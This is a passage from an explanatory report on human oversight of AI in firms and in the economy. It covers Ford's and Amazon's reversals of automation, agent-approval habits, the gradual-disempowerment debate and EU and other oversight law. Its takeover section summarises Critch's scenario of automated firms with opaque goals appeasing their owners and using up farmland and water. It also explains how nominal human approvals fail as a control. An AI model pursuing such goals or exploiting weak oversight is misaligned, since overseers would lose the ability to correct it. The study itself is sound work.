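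According to Poon, the engineers left before they could pass on their knowledge to the automated tools, so the tools amplified weak information instead of catching design flaws. Ford's managers and remaining engineers presumably still had formal authority to approve designs, since none of the reports describes an AI system with that power. But the less experienced they were, the harder it would have been for them to notice when a tool had missed something. Control could therefore pass to the tools in practice without any change to the approval procedure.

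Over three years, Ford then rehired, newly hired or promoted about 350 experienced engineers. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that some came from Ford's suppliers. The engineers train junior staff and run compulsory weekly design reviews, where they check parts for possible failures before the drawings reach a factory. This returned real authority over designs to people who could judge them.

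Ford kept the AI, and the veteran engineers help improve it by correcting its tools and rebuilding their training data. The company also added more than 100,000 automated software tests and a 40-person software quality team. In 33 plants, an AI vision system now checks details like hose connections and alerts an operator, who corrects any fault. Ford may well use more AI than it did before the engineers came back.

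Ford changed so many things at once that nobody can isolate the effect of the 350 engineers. It rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in JD Power's 2026 survey of initial quality, with 152 problems per 100 vehicles. But by late June 2026 it had issued 51 recalls that year, covering more than 11 million vehicles, more than twice as many recalls as any other carmaker in the US. The survey covers only the first 90 days of ownership, while recalls often affect vehicles designed years earlier, so both results could be consistent with better engineering today. Ford expects recalls to fall but would not say when.

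The recovery was also slow. Ford began hiring the veterans around 2023, but recalls were costing it $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, and in 2025 it set an industry record for recalls in a single year. Ford was also fortunate to find enough people with decades of experience at its suppliers and among its former employees. If the whole industry had let such people go ten years earlier, many of them would have retired by the time Ford needed them.

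### How do people's habits change as they use an agent?

Individual programmers go through a change like the one at Google, but much faster. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic (2026) studied how people use Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Users can approve its actions one at a time or have them all approved automatically. New users chose automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with several hundred sessions of experience chose it in over 40%.

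The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.) This suggests that they moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, and did not just stop paying attention. Users have formal authority either way. A new user who reads each request also has real authority over each action, while an experienced user leaves most individual actions to the agent and controls its general direction.

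The higher interruption rate doesn't prove better oversight. People who have turned on automatic approval can stop a mistake only by interrupting, while people who approve each action can refuse it instead, so the same vigilance would produce more interruptions in the first group. Anthropic also did not measure how many bad actions either group missed. People who disliked the agent probably gave up before their hundredth session, so some of the difference may reflect who kept using it rather than a change in anyone's habits.

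Anthropic's data on its own employees is a little more informative because it includes results. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The results would probably not have improved if people had merely become careless. But Anthropic was measuring its own product and used its own model to judge success, and a task can look successful while leaving a fault in the code.

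The agent also influences when people step in. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. These requests can direct a person's attention to a problem, but only if the agent recognises it.

In *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, says that people asked to approve an agent's actions one by one will do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." He gives no data on agents, but his view fits the earlier evidence on reviewers with too much to check. If he is right, a new user who approves every action may soon have less real control than an experienced one who watches for trouble and interrupts.

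### How often does control come back?

Nobody seems to have counted how often companies take decisions back from machines, and the four cases can't supply a rate. Ford is the only clear reversal among them, so even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of reversals would run from under 1% to about 80%. They aren't a random sample, because Google publicised a success and Ford's managers discussed their mistake after the company had reached the top of a quality ranking. A factory that quietly restored an approval step, or one where the planner stopped reading the schedules, would not have made the news.

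Counting news stories would not help much. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects articles about AI incidents and labels them automatically. OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures* lists eleven articles about Ford. The monitor labels seven as reports of an AI incident and four as background information, although all eleven describe the same events. It even gives two Bloomberg articles different labels.

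Surveys come closer to measuring whether people have taken control back from AI, but they usually count something else. S&P Global reported in 2025 that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects that year, up from 17% the year before. Many of those projects never had authority over anything, so ending them didn't return any to people. In another 2025 survey, by the workforce-software company Orgvue, 39% of business leaders said they had made staff redundant because of AI, and 55% of those leaders admitted they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. They may not have rehired anyone, however.

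Even a single company can be hard to classify. In October 2025, Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system of coordinated robot arms, and Project Eluna, an AI system that advises warehouse operators. In February 2026, Amazon added a note to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) saying that it no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations but is keeping the underlying technology. Dropping Blue Jay reversed some automation, but the robots had been moving packages, not deciding how to run a warehouse.

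Amazon restored some human authority in March 2026, after its shopping website had four serious failures in one week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the company used a regular technology meeting to examine the causes, which included bad advice that an AI agent had taken from an out-of-date internal page. Amazon then added human checks on code changes made with AI. In the same year, some of its planners wanted less human discretion in its warehouses. A count of reversals would need to track particular decisions, such as who approves a code change or assigns a worker, because a company can increase human control in one area while reducing it in another.

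### What would show that a company has ceded control?

A company that delegates well and one that is losing control can have the same record of overrides. Suppose managers used to stop 60 of a system's bad recommendations each month, and now stop 12. The last two columns show two possible explanations.

| | Last year | Now, if the system improved | Now, if managers gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations | 120 | 24 | 120 |
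| Bad recommendations that managers stop | 60 | 12 | 12 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Bad recommendations that go through | 60 | 12 | 108 |

To find out which explanation is right, the company has to examine a sample of the recommendations that nobody overrode, because an override log like ALAP's contains only the cases where somebody objected. A low catch rate does show that the managers' formal authority now has little effect, but it doesn't prove that delegation was a mistake, since review can cost more than it saves.

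It also matters why people stopped intervening. Amazon's vendor managers were delegating sensibly if they overrode the software less because its forecasts had improved, but the company was losing useful information if they still knew about the marketing campaigns and didn't want to justify an override. Amazon could have tested this by no longer requiring a justification in some randomly chosen product categories. If overrides there had risen and increased profit, the rule had been suppressing good judgement, but if the extra overrides had lost money, the rule was probably sensible.

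When delegation is well judged, people notice if a machine gets worse and take decisions back, as Amazon did with its code and Ford did with its designs. But in both cases the failures were expensive and hard to miss. A company that took back a decision because its own measurements showed a decline, before customers noticed, would be stronger evidence of control.

If people tried to take a decision back and failed because nobody had the skill, staff or permission to do so, that would be evidence that they had ceded control. None of these cases includes such a failure. In Amazon's warehouse trial, a single message stopped enforcement within minutes, but the software was running at only a few sites. The same request would be a much harder test of human control once every warehouse depended on the software.

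## Could losses of control inside firms add up to a loss of control over the economy?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI gradually takes over jobs and decisions, even if no machine tries to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set it out most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that the loss could become permanent and might even end in human extinction. Some of it would happen inside firms, as managers stop making the decisions they still formally approve. But people also influence firms from outside, as customers, workers, owners and voters, and the hypothesis is right only if that influence fades too.

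### How do people steer an economy?

People exercise explicit control over the economy when they boycott a company, go on strike, refuse to work in an industry or vote for a government that will regulate it. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit control, which comes from the economy's need for human workers and customers, matters more. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply a person's coffee without having to care about her, because they want wages and she has money to pay them, usually from doing work that somebody else needs. When they wrote the paper, consumer spending was about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP went to pay for labour.

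Workers can also restrain a firm by refusing to do the work. To use a poisonous solvent, the hypothetical circuit-board plant would have to find people willing to handle it. Once robots do the work, the plant no longer needs workers to agree, though a regulator could still forbid the solvent.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a forum essay, objects that Kulveit and colleagues never show that the economy serves people well today. But their argument needs only the weaker claim that people have some influence now and that AI could remove it.

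### Four pressures to replace people

The first pressure is competition, which discourages human oversight across a whole economy much as it does in a single firm.

The second is scale. A planner takes years to train, but a company can copy a scheduling system for little more than the cost of the computers. Investors therefore have a reason to prefer companies that can grow without hiring.

The third is a gap in regulation, because governments tax and protect human labour in ways that don't apply to software. Suppose a planner costs 50,000 euros in wages and 10,000 in payroll taxes, and software that does the same job costs 55,000. The company saves 5,000 by choosing the software, even though the planner would have been cheaper without the tax. This difference in taxes is real, but Kulveit and colleagues exaggerate when they say that AI operates in a "regulatory vacuum", since laws on product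 safety and data protection already applied to many of its uses.

The last is *anticipatory disinvestment*, in which people stop developing a skill because they expect machines to replace it. Suppose a course in production planning costs a student 60,000 euros in fees and lost pay, and raises her pay by 10,000 a year. Over a 20-year career, she would earn 200,000 more. If she expects software to replace planners in five years, she would earn back only 50,000, so she is right not to take the course. When enough students make the same choice, companies run short of planners and need the software more. This could happen even if the software turned out worse than expected.

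### Getting richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may become richer but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is rich. The table shows the difference with invented numbers.

| | Today | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
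|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Workers' share of income | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Workers' total pay | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Price of necessities | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Necessities that their pay could buy | 60 | 100 | 25 |

Workers earn the same in the last two columns, but in the last one AI companies have bid up the price of land and energy, so people can afford less than half of what they could before. People might also have income from shares or government benefits, which would make absolute disempowerment less likely. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, but point out that people living on such income could still lose their say over what the economy produces.

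### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, describes how an economy might stop needing people. In its scenario, software first helps managers and then replaces them, because companies that automate their decisions work faster. Automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other. With robots doing the physical work, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

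For a while, people do well. The companies give their former workers generous retirement packages and sell goods very cheaply. This makes it hard to bring a legal case against them, since competition cases mostly depend on whether consumers are worse off. Board members can't tell if the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water.

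Critch tells the story in several versions. In one, companies automate engineering before management. In another, regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. The result is the same each time because competition drives every version. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which will get there no matter who is in front, even if one person briefly wanders off. If he is right, making one company's AI safer won't be enough, because a less careful competitor can take that company's place.

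The companies' motive is the weakest part of the story. If their AI managers do what the owners want, the owners can tell them to pay out the profits or stop draining the rivers. Critch describes the companies' real objectives as opaque results of their training, so he partly assumes that the owners have already lost control.

Competition alone could still favour companies that give people less. Suppose two equally large groups of automated companies both earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other pays a tenth of its earnings to human owners and so grows by 9%. After 50 years, the second group has grown to 74 times its original size, but its share of the total has fallen from 50% to about 39%. This is a slow form of relative disempowerment. People would go hungry only if the faster-growing companies also took the land, water or energy that people rely on, and governments let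 them.

### Can owners judge what they own?

Shareholders can replace a company's directors, and directors can dismiss a manager or switch to another AI system. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes corporations run by AI but owned by people, relies partly on these powers. It accepts that such corporations could come to control much of the economy, but argues that the profits from automation have to go somewhere and that a human owner has no reason to let an AI system spend the company's money on its own aims. It leaves other kinds of disempowerment for politics to address.

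The owner has the right incentive, but she also needs to notice what the system is doing. She can judge it by its profits without understanding any of its decisions, as most shareholders already judge human managers. This protects her money fairly well, but it is a poor way to catch harm that appears only after ten years, or that falls on other people and never reaches the accounts. The richest tenth of American households hold most of the country's shares, so even if owners kept full control of automated companies, most people could still lose the influence they now have as workers.

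Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that owning capital isn't enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. However, the aristocrats owned land when factories were becoming more important, so people who own the AI companies would be in a better position.

### Will people's work shift to control?

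Two computer scientists at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gave the best-known opposing view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect people's work to shift towards controlling AI, which includes specifying tasks, monitoring results and limiting what a system can do. A similar shift happened in factories, where many people now supervise machines that do work once done by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor also think companies have a commercial reason to keep control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

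They expect this to take decades because organisations can change only at human speed. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says of labour that "everything will change yet mostly stay the same." In a 2026 interview that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he predicts that AI will do any task people can specify precisely, while people keep the work in between, including deciding what to do next and handling unprecedented situations. He thinks people are very unlikely to leave this work to AI because of "unknown unknowns".

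If Narayanan is right, people at the circuit-board plant would keep the most important work. But *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, another forum post, points out that he also expects AI to take over most of the decisions a chief executive like Apple's Tim Cook makes. An executive who approves whatever the system recommends would have little real authority, but a survey of jobs would still count this as control work. There is some reason to worry about this, because reviewers at the software company silently approved more and more changes, although its code did not get noticeably worse.

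*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a technology can have gradual effects without being like earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues also expect gradual change, and a slow transition gives people more time to respond but also more time to lose their skills. The speed of change therefore can't settle which side is right unless change becomes very fast. In his keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity. AI that rapidly improves itself could be one, though he says he isn't very worried about it.

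### Would people resist?

Feedback can reinforce a change or dampen it. Cheaper AI leads more companies to use it, which pays for better AI. But if AI puts many people out of work, they may vote for limits that slow it down. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual loss of control include only reinforcing feedback, and that people in them watch their own decline without organising against it.

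Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, in which English farm workers destroyed threshing machines. They show that people resist, but he concedes that their direct effects were often short-lived, and the machines still spread. The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 is a better example for his case. The writers stopped work for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. However, they won partly because the studios still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would take away this kind of bargaining power, so on their view resistance is most likely to work early.

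Jedlička also thinks a single worldwide slide is unlikely because countries will differ. The European Union, for example, might absorb the shock better than the United States because it has stronger protections for workers. This is a good objection to the prediction that every country will follow the same path, but it is less reassuring if the least careful countries grow fastest and the others depend on trade with them. Jedlička thinks people whose jobs depend on AI might also form a political bloc to defend it against resistance.

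His criticism is a little too strong, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss how governments might restrain the economy. They argue that this could move the problem instead of solving it. If a government taxes AI companies and supports the people they replace, those people depend on a government that no longer depends on their work or taxes. The closest existing examples are rentier states, which live mainly on income from resources such as oil.

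*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws on the same comparison to recommend passing a tax on AI use soon, before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. Its claim that most people in rentier states such as Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty is too strong. Saudi Arabia is rich, and its government gives citizens many benefits but little say, so their position looks more like relative disempowerment than absolute. Norway also gets a great deal of money from oil, but it was a stable democracy before it found any and has remained one. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive a large change in how the state earns its money.

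### Does the loss become permanent?

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that governments will lose the ability to resist. Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slow, structural risks. Sahoo expects the habit to get worse when AI systems select information for how well it holds attention. Institutions would then move their experts from prevention to emergencies and delegate more decisions to AI systems to save time. Eventually nobody would be able to challenge the systems, which would keep pursuing the values that prevailed when people set them up.

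Sahoo models an institution's ability to contest AI decisions, C, from one year to the next:

C(next year) = C × (1 − δD − αU)

D is the share of decisions it delegates without human deliberation, and U is 1 if its own capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, based on research on how organisations and people lose skills. An institution that delegated everything and never used its own judgement would therefore lose 17% of its capacity each year, and half of it in under four years. In the simulations, institutions pass the point of no return after about 18 years. Formal procedures for challenging decisions delay this to about 25 years, and protected budgets for prevention delay it to about 38.

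These dates are not forecasts. The equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never rise. The model can show how quickly an institution might decline under Sahoo's assumptions, but not whether it could recover, because it leaves out the dampening feedback that Jedlička asks for.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat the permanence of a loss of control as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Their failure-mode analysis divides the path to permanent loss into three transitions. First, people transfer important decisions to AI. Then they lose meaningful influence, though they may keep formal authority. Finally, they lose every realistic way of regaining that influence. Evidence for one transition doesn't establish the next, and delegation alone proves very little. People can have meaningful influence without supervising every action,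 as long as they can still challenge decisions and change what the systems are for.

Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish how much influence people have now from the probability that they will avoid losing it for good. A country under military occupation has little influence over its own affairs, but may well regain it. People might still be able to regain control of a heavily automated economy, while a much less automated one could already be close to the point where nobody could.

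### The disputed step from the firm to the economy

Most people in this debate accept that firms will delegate many more decisions to AI. They disagree about whether people outside a firm could still correct it once the people inside no longer can.

People outside a firm can sometimes control what it does even when the people inside don't, so losses of control inside firms don't simply add up to a loss of control over the economy. A shopper who knows nothing about baking can stop buying bad bread, and a government can ban a solvent without understanding the schedule of the plant that uses it. Even if software made every decision in every bakery, customers with money and a choice of bakeries would still influence what the bakeries produced.

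But outside control depends on people having money, bargaining power and enough knowledge to see what is going wrong, and these could all decline across the economy at once, even if most firms never changed. If automated companies grow from 10% of an industry's spending to 60%, machines decide how to spend six times as large a share as before, although no company has changed how it makes decisions.

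Something similar has happened with wages. *Minimum Wages, Firm Size Distribution, and the Labor Share* (2025) describes research showing that the share of income the typical US manufacturer spent on labour rose by 3 percentage points between 1967 and 2012. But business moved to a few very profitable firms that spent proportionally less on workers, so labour's share fell in manufacturing as a whole, which a study of typical firms would have missed.

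### What could economists measure?

Labour's share of national income is the easiest indicator to get. If it fell towards zero, people would clearly have lost one source of influence, but a moderate fall is harder to interpret. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, technology that lowered labour's share would raise wages. The estimate assumes competitive markets, and the study warns of political trouble if workers own little of the capital. Rising wages aren't proof of safety either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages grow while some tasks still need people, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything.

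Labour's share of income could also stay high while control shifted. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. The people on those teams would still have jobs and wages.

The share of spending that machines decide would be a more direct measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision and what fraction of major corporate decisions they mostly make. But company records show who approved a purchase, which is only formal authority. Suppose that, of a company's 100 million euros in spending, software spends 20 million on its own and proposes another 70 million for buyers to approve, while people choose the last 10 million themselves. The records would show machines deciding 20% of the spending. If the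 buyers properly examine only a tenth of what they approve, the real figure is about 83%. Economists would have to check a sample of the approvals to estimate the real figure.

Sahoo proposes counting how often people challenge AI recommendations and comparing how long people and machines take to decide. Neither measure is enough by itself to show a loss of control. People also challenge recommendations less often when the recommendations improve, as with overrides in a single firm, and a machine can be a thousand times faster than a person at a task that is easy to undo.

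How long a delegation takes to reverse bears most directly on whether the loss of control is permanent. Suppose a company needs five planners to replace its scheduling software, and colleges train 500 a year. It could probably hire them within months. If a fault in the same software forced 1,000 companies to replace it at once, they would need 5,000 planners, or ten years' worth of graduates. New colleges could shorten the ten years, but they would need teachers who still knew how to plan a factory by hand. Ford could take back some of its design work partly because its suppliers still employed experienced engineers.

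## What do laws and standards require of human oversight at work?

The European Union has probably gone further than any other large economy in requiring companies to keep people in charge of their machines, but as of early December 2026, its main rules on human oversight of AI do not apply yet. They will mostly cover systems that manage workers or protect safety, and will leave out most software that schedules production, designs products or advises a board.

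| EU or German rule | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions about individuals | In force since 2018 |
| German Works Constitution Act | Technology that can monitor staff | In force |
| Platform Work Directive | Decisions about people who work through apps | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| New Product Liability Directive | Injury and damage from defective products, including software | Covers products sold after 9 December 2026 |
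| Machinery Regulation | Machines, including those that learn | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Human oversight of high-risk AI | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

### Which systems does the AI Act cover?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, and companies were due to meet them from August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

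The delay came partly because companies had no technical standards to follow. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had since published only one of the standards. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mainly bought time.

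Some systems may be exempt from the duties for much longer. The rules will cover a system sold before the deadline only once its design changes significantly, and the vendor can keep selling identical units under the same exemption. A factory could therefore buy a 2027 model in 2029 and have none of the new oversight duties. But most vendors update their software often, so few will be able to rely on the exemption for long.

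A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, such as a lift or a pressure vessel. The 2026 amendments narrowed this category. AI that only optimises performance, automates a task or checks quality for reasons unrelated to safety no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. If the ENEOS plant were in Europe, its valve controller might well fall outside the category, because it saves steam and separate interlocks limit the harm it could do.

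Other systems are high-risk because of what companies use them for. The Act's list includes AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure, but not in factories generally. It also includes AI used to hire, promote, dismiss or evaluate workers, or to assign tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, this extends to freelancers and platform workers.

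A small change in how software assigns work can make it high-risk. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, assigning tasks by availability or location is not high-risk, but assigning them by reliability metrics is, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* lists shift-scheduling algorithms among the tools the Commission presumes to be high-risk. At the hypothetical circuit-board plant, software that assigns orders to production lines would not be high-risk, but software that gives the slowest workers the night shift would be.

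A company can't avoid the rules for high-risk AI systems by having a manager sign every roster an AI system produces. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement has "no effect on the classification" because it does not change the system's purpose. Dividing the work among several AI agents doesn't avoid the rules either, because the Commission would assess the agents together.

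### What must the overseer be able to do?

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended, requires companies that make high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the requirement does not cover threats to a company's profits. Oversight must also be in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy.

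If the circuit-board plant's scheduler also assigned workers to lines based on their past speed, it would be high-risk. The table shows what Article 14 would then require its maker to enable.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | At the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and spot anomalies | She knows it has no data on how tired people are |
| 14(4)(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Training or a message on the screen warns her |
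| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows if a score of 0.7 is a probability or a ranking |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or override its output | She can move a worker back to the day shift |
| 14(4)(e) | Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can stop it without leaving half the lines on an old plan |

The clause on automation bias is weak because it only requires that the overseer can stay aware of the bias. Someone with three seconds per order can know all about automation bias and still be unable to check anything. The system's maker can warn her about it, but her employer decides how much she has to review.

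The last two clauses give the overseer power to act, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve decisions in advance. A system that acts first and reports afterwards could comply if a competent person can monitor, correct and stop it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an employer that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also monitor the system and, if it seems to present a serious enough risk, suspend it and inform the authorities. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work. A company that breaks these rules could face a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two.

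Together, the two articles cover three of the five conditions for a meaningful final say: information, competence and the power to act. They cover time only if "support" includes it, and they don't cover freedom from penalty. The employer also has no explicit duty to measure how many of the system's mistakes the overseer catches.

### Machines that learn

The Machinery Regulation, which will replace a 2006 directive in January 2027, includes rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning machines that learn to act differently. If such a system performs a safety function, an independent body must assess it before sale. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, even after it has learned something new and even when no operator is paying attention, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. The maker must ensure that safety software records data on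 its decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

In 2026 the EU removed machinery from most of the AI Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says the protection was moved, not dropped, because the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. That is mostly right about design, but the list of articles the Commission must reflect includes Article 14 and omits Article 26. A maker would have to build a machine that people can oversee, but this part of the law would not require the employer to assign anyone competent to oversee it. The gap is smaller than this suggests because other workplace-safety laws already require employers to provide training and safe equipment.

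The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as the interlocks that shut down a reactor, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. Both are voluntary, but regulators often treat them as evidence of good practice. They rate a safety function from level 1 to level 4 by how rarely it fails when needed. A level 1 function fails less than once in every 10 times it is needed, and the limit becomes ten times stricter with each level, reaching less than once in 10,000 at level 4.

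Suppose the pressure in a reactor would exceed its limit once every five years, and the company will accept an explosion once in 10,000 years. Its protection can then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which calls for a level 3 interlock. The company can also count on an operator to respond to a separate alarm, but only up to a limit that engineers set in advance, usually a tenfold reduction in risk. With that reduction, the interlock may fail once in every 200 times it is needed, which is level 2.

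The engineers must also test the interlock regularly to show that it still meets its target. The AI Act has no comparable target for human overseers. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at level 2 or above.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has clearer requirements for safety functions, covers cybersecurity, and incorporates earlier guidance on people working beside robots without a fence. Like earlier editions, it protects a technician who goes inside the fence to program a robot with a hand-held controller. Nothing else may start the robot while she has control, and it stops if she lets go of a switch. This gives her authority over the robot's movements, however much production is lost, but not over what it makes.

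### Decisions about workers

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone that seriously affect them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

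A company can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token reviewer. European data protection authorities advise that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court found that Uber had closed several drivers' accounts with human involvement that was little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Both courts considered what had determined the outcome in practice, rather than who had the formal authority to decide it.

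Article 22 covers only decisions about individuals, so it doesn't apply when a scheduler moves an order from Tuesday to Thursday. Workers can also usually challenge a decision only after it has harmed them. Article 22 no longer applies if a reviewer has real influence over the decision, even when her interventions are usually wrong.

The Platform Work Directive goes further, but only for companies that organise work through digital platforms, such as food-delivery apps, so it doesn't cover an ordinary factory. A person must take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can get written reasons and ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. The platform must also employ enough people to oversee its systems, let them override automated decisions, and protect them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. These rules address time and freedom from penalty,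 the two conditions that the AI Act handles worst. In a country that missed the December deadline, workers generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

German works councils, which employees elect, have a stronger right because they can use it before a system starts. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology meant to monitor workers' behaviour or performance, and Germany's labour courts apply this rule to any technology that can do so. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with members from both sides and a neutral chair decides. Councils have a similar right over when shifts start and end. Since 2021, the law has presumed that a council needs an outside expert when it assesses AI, and the employer normally pays for one.

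Almost any scheduler that records who approved or changed a plan could therefore need the council's agreement. A programme to measure how many bad schedules each planner catches could need it too, because the results would also show how well each planner performs. The council might worry that managers would use the figures to discipline people, and could insist that results be reported only for whole teams.

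The right has limits. In 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a council's attempt to stop staff using ChatGPT through their own accounts, partly because the employer couldn't see what they did there. The law protects workers from surveillance more directly than it protects their influence over decisions. When a company plans a major restructuring, it must consult the council and try to reach an agreement. The council can't veto the restructuring and can only force the company to soften the effects on workers, for example through severance pay.

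### The United States and China

The United States has no general federal law on automated management. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. But from January 2027, the state's privacy rules will require many businesses to tell workers when they use automated technology to hire, dismiss or assign work, and in some cases to let them opt out.

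These California rules apply only if the technology replaces or largely replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a high-risk system remains high-risk even with such a person involved. California's approach gives companies a reason to provide real review, but a worker would find it hard to prove that a manager had barely looked at the output.

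A California warehouse law, in force since 2022, also bans production quotas that prevent workers from taking their breaks. The ban applies whether a person or software set the quota, so protection doesn't depend on a manager overriding the software.

Since 2021, China's personal information law has given people the right to refuse decisions that significantly affect them and are made by software alone. China's newer measures for AI agents are more technical. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) reports seven national standards on how agents identify themselves, find each other, work together and use outside tools.

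In November 2026, a state research institute and companies including Huawei and Alibaba launched a voluntary code for AI agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). The 20 founding organisations promised to improve internal oversight, but also to speed up deployment in manufacturing. CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026) describes a forum on testing the reliability of industrial agents, held at a Beijing conference in early December. Such tests could show how often an agent fails, but they wouldn't determine who may overrule it.

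### Who gets the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a common result of automation. She argued in 2019 that when something goes wrong, the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples was Three Mile Island, where early accounts focused on the operators' mistakes.

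In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and they criticised both her and Uber's safety practices. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Overseers who neglect a job they could have done deserve some of the blame, so it matters whether they had a realistic chance to prevent the harm.

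The AI Act places duties and fines on companies, not on the individual overseer, as its defenders can also point out. But she still has to answer to her employer, and the Act does little to protect her in that relationship.

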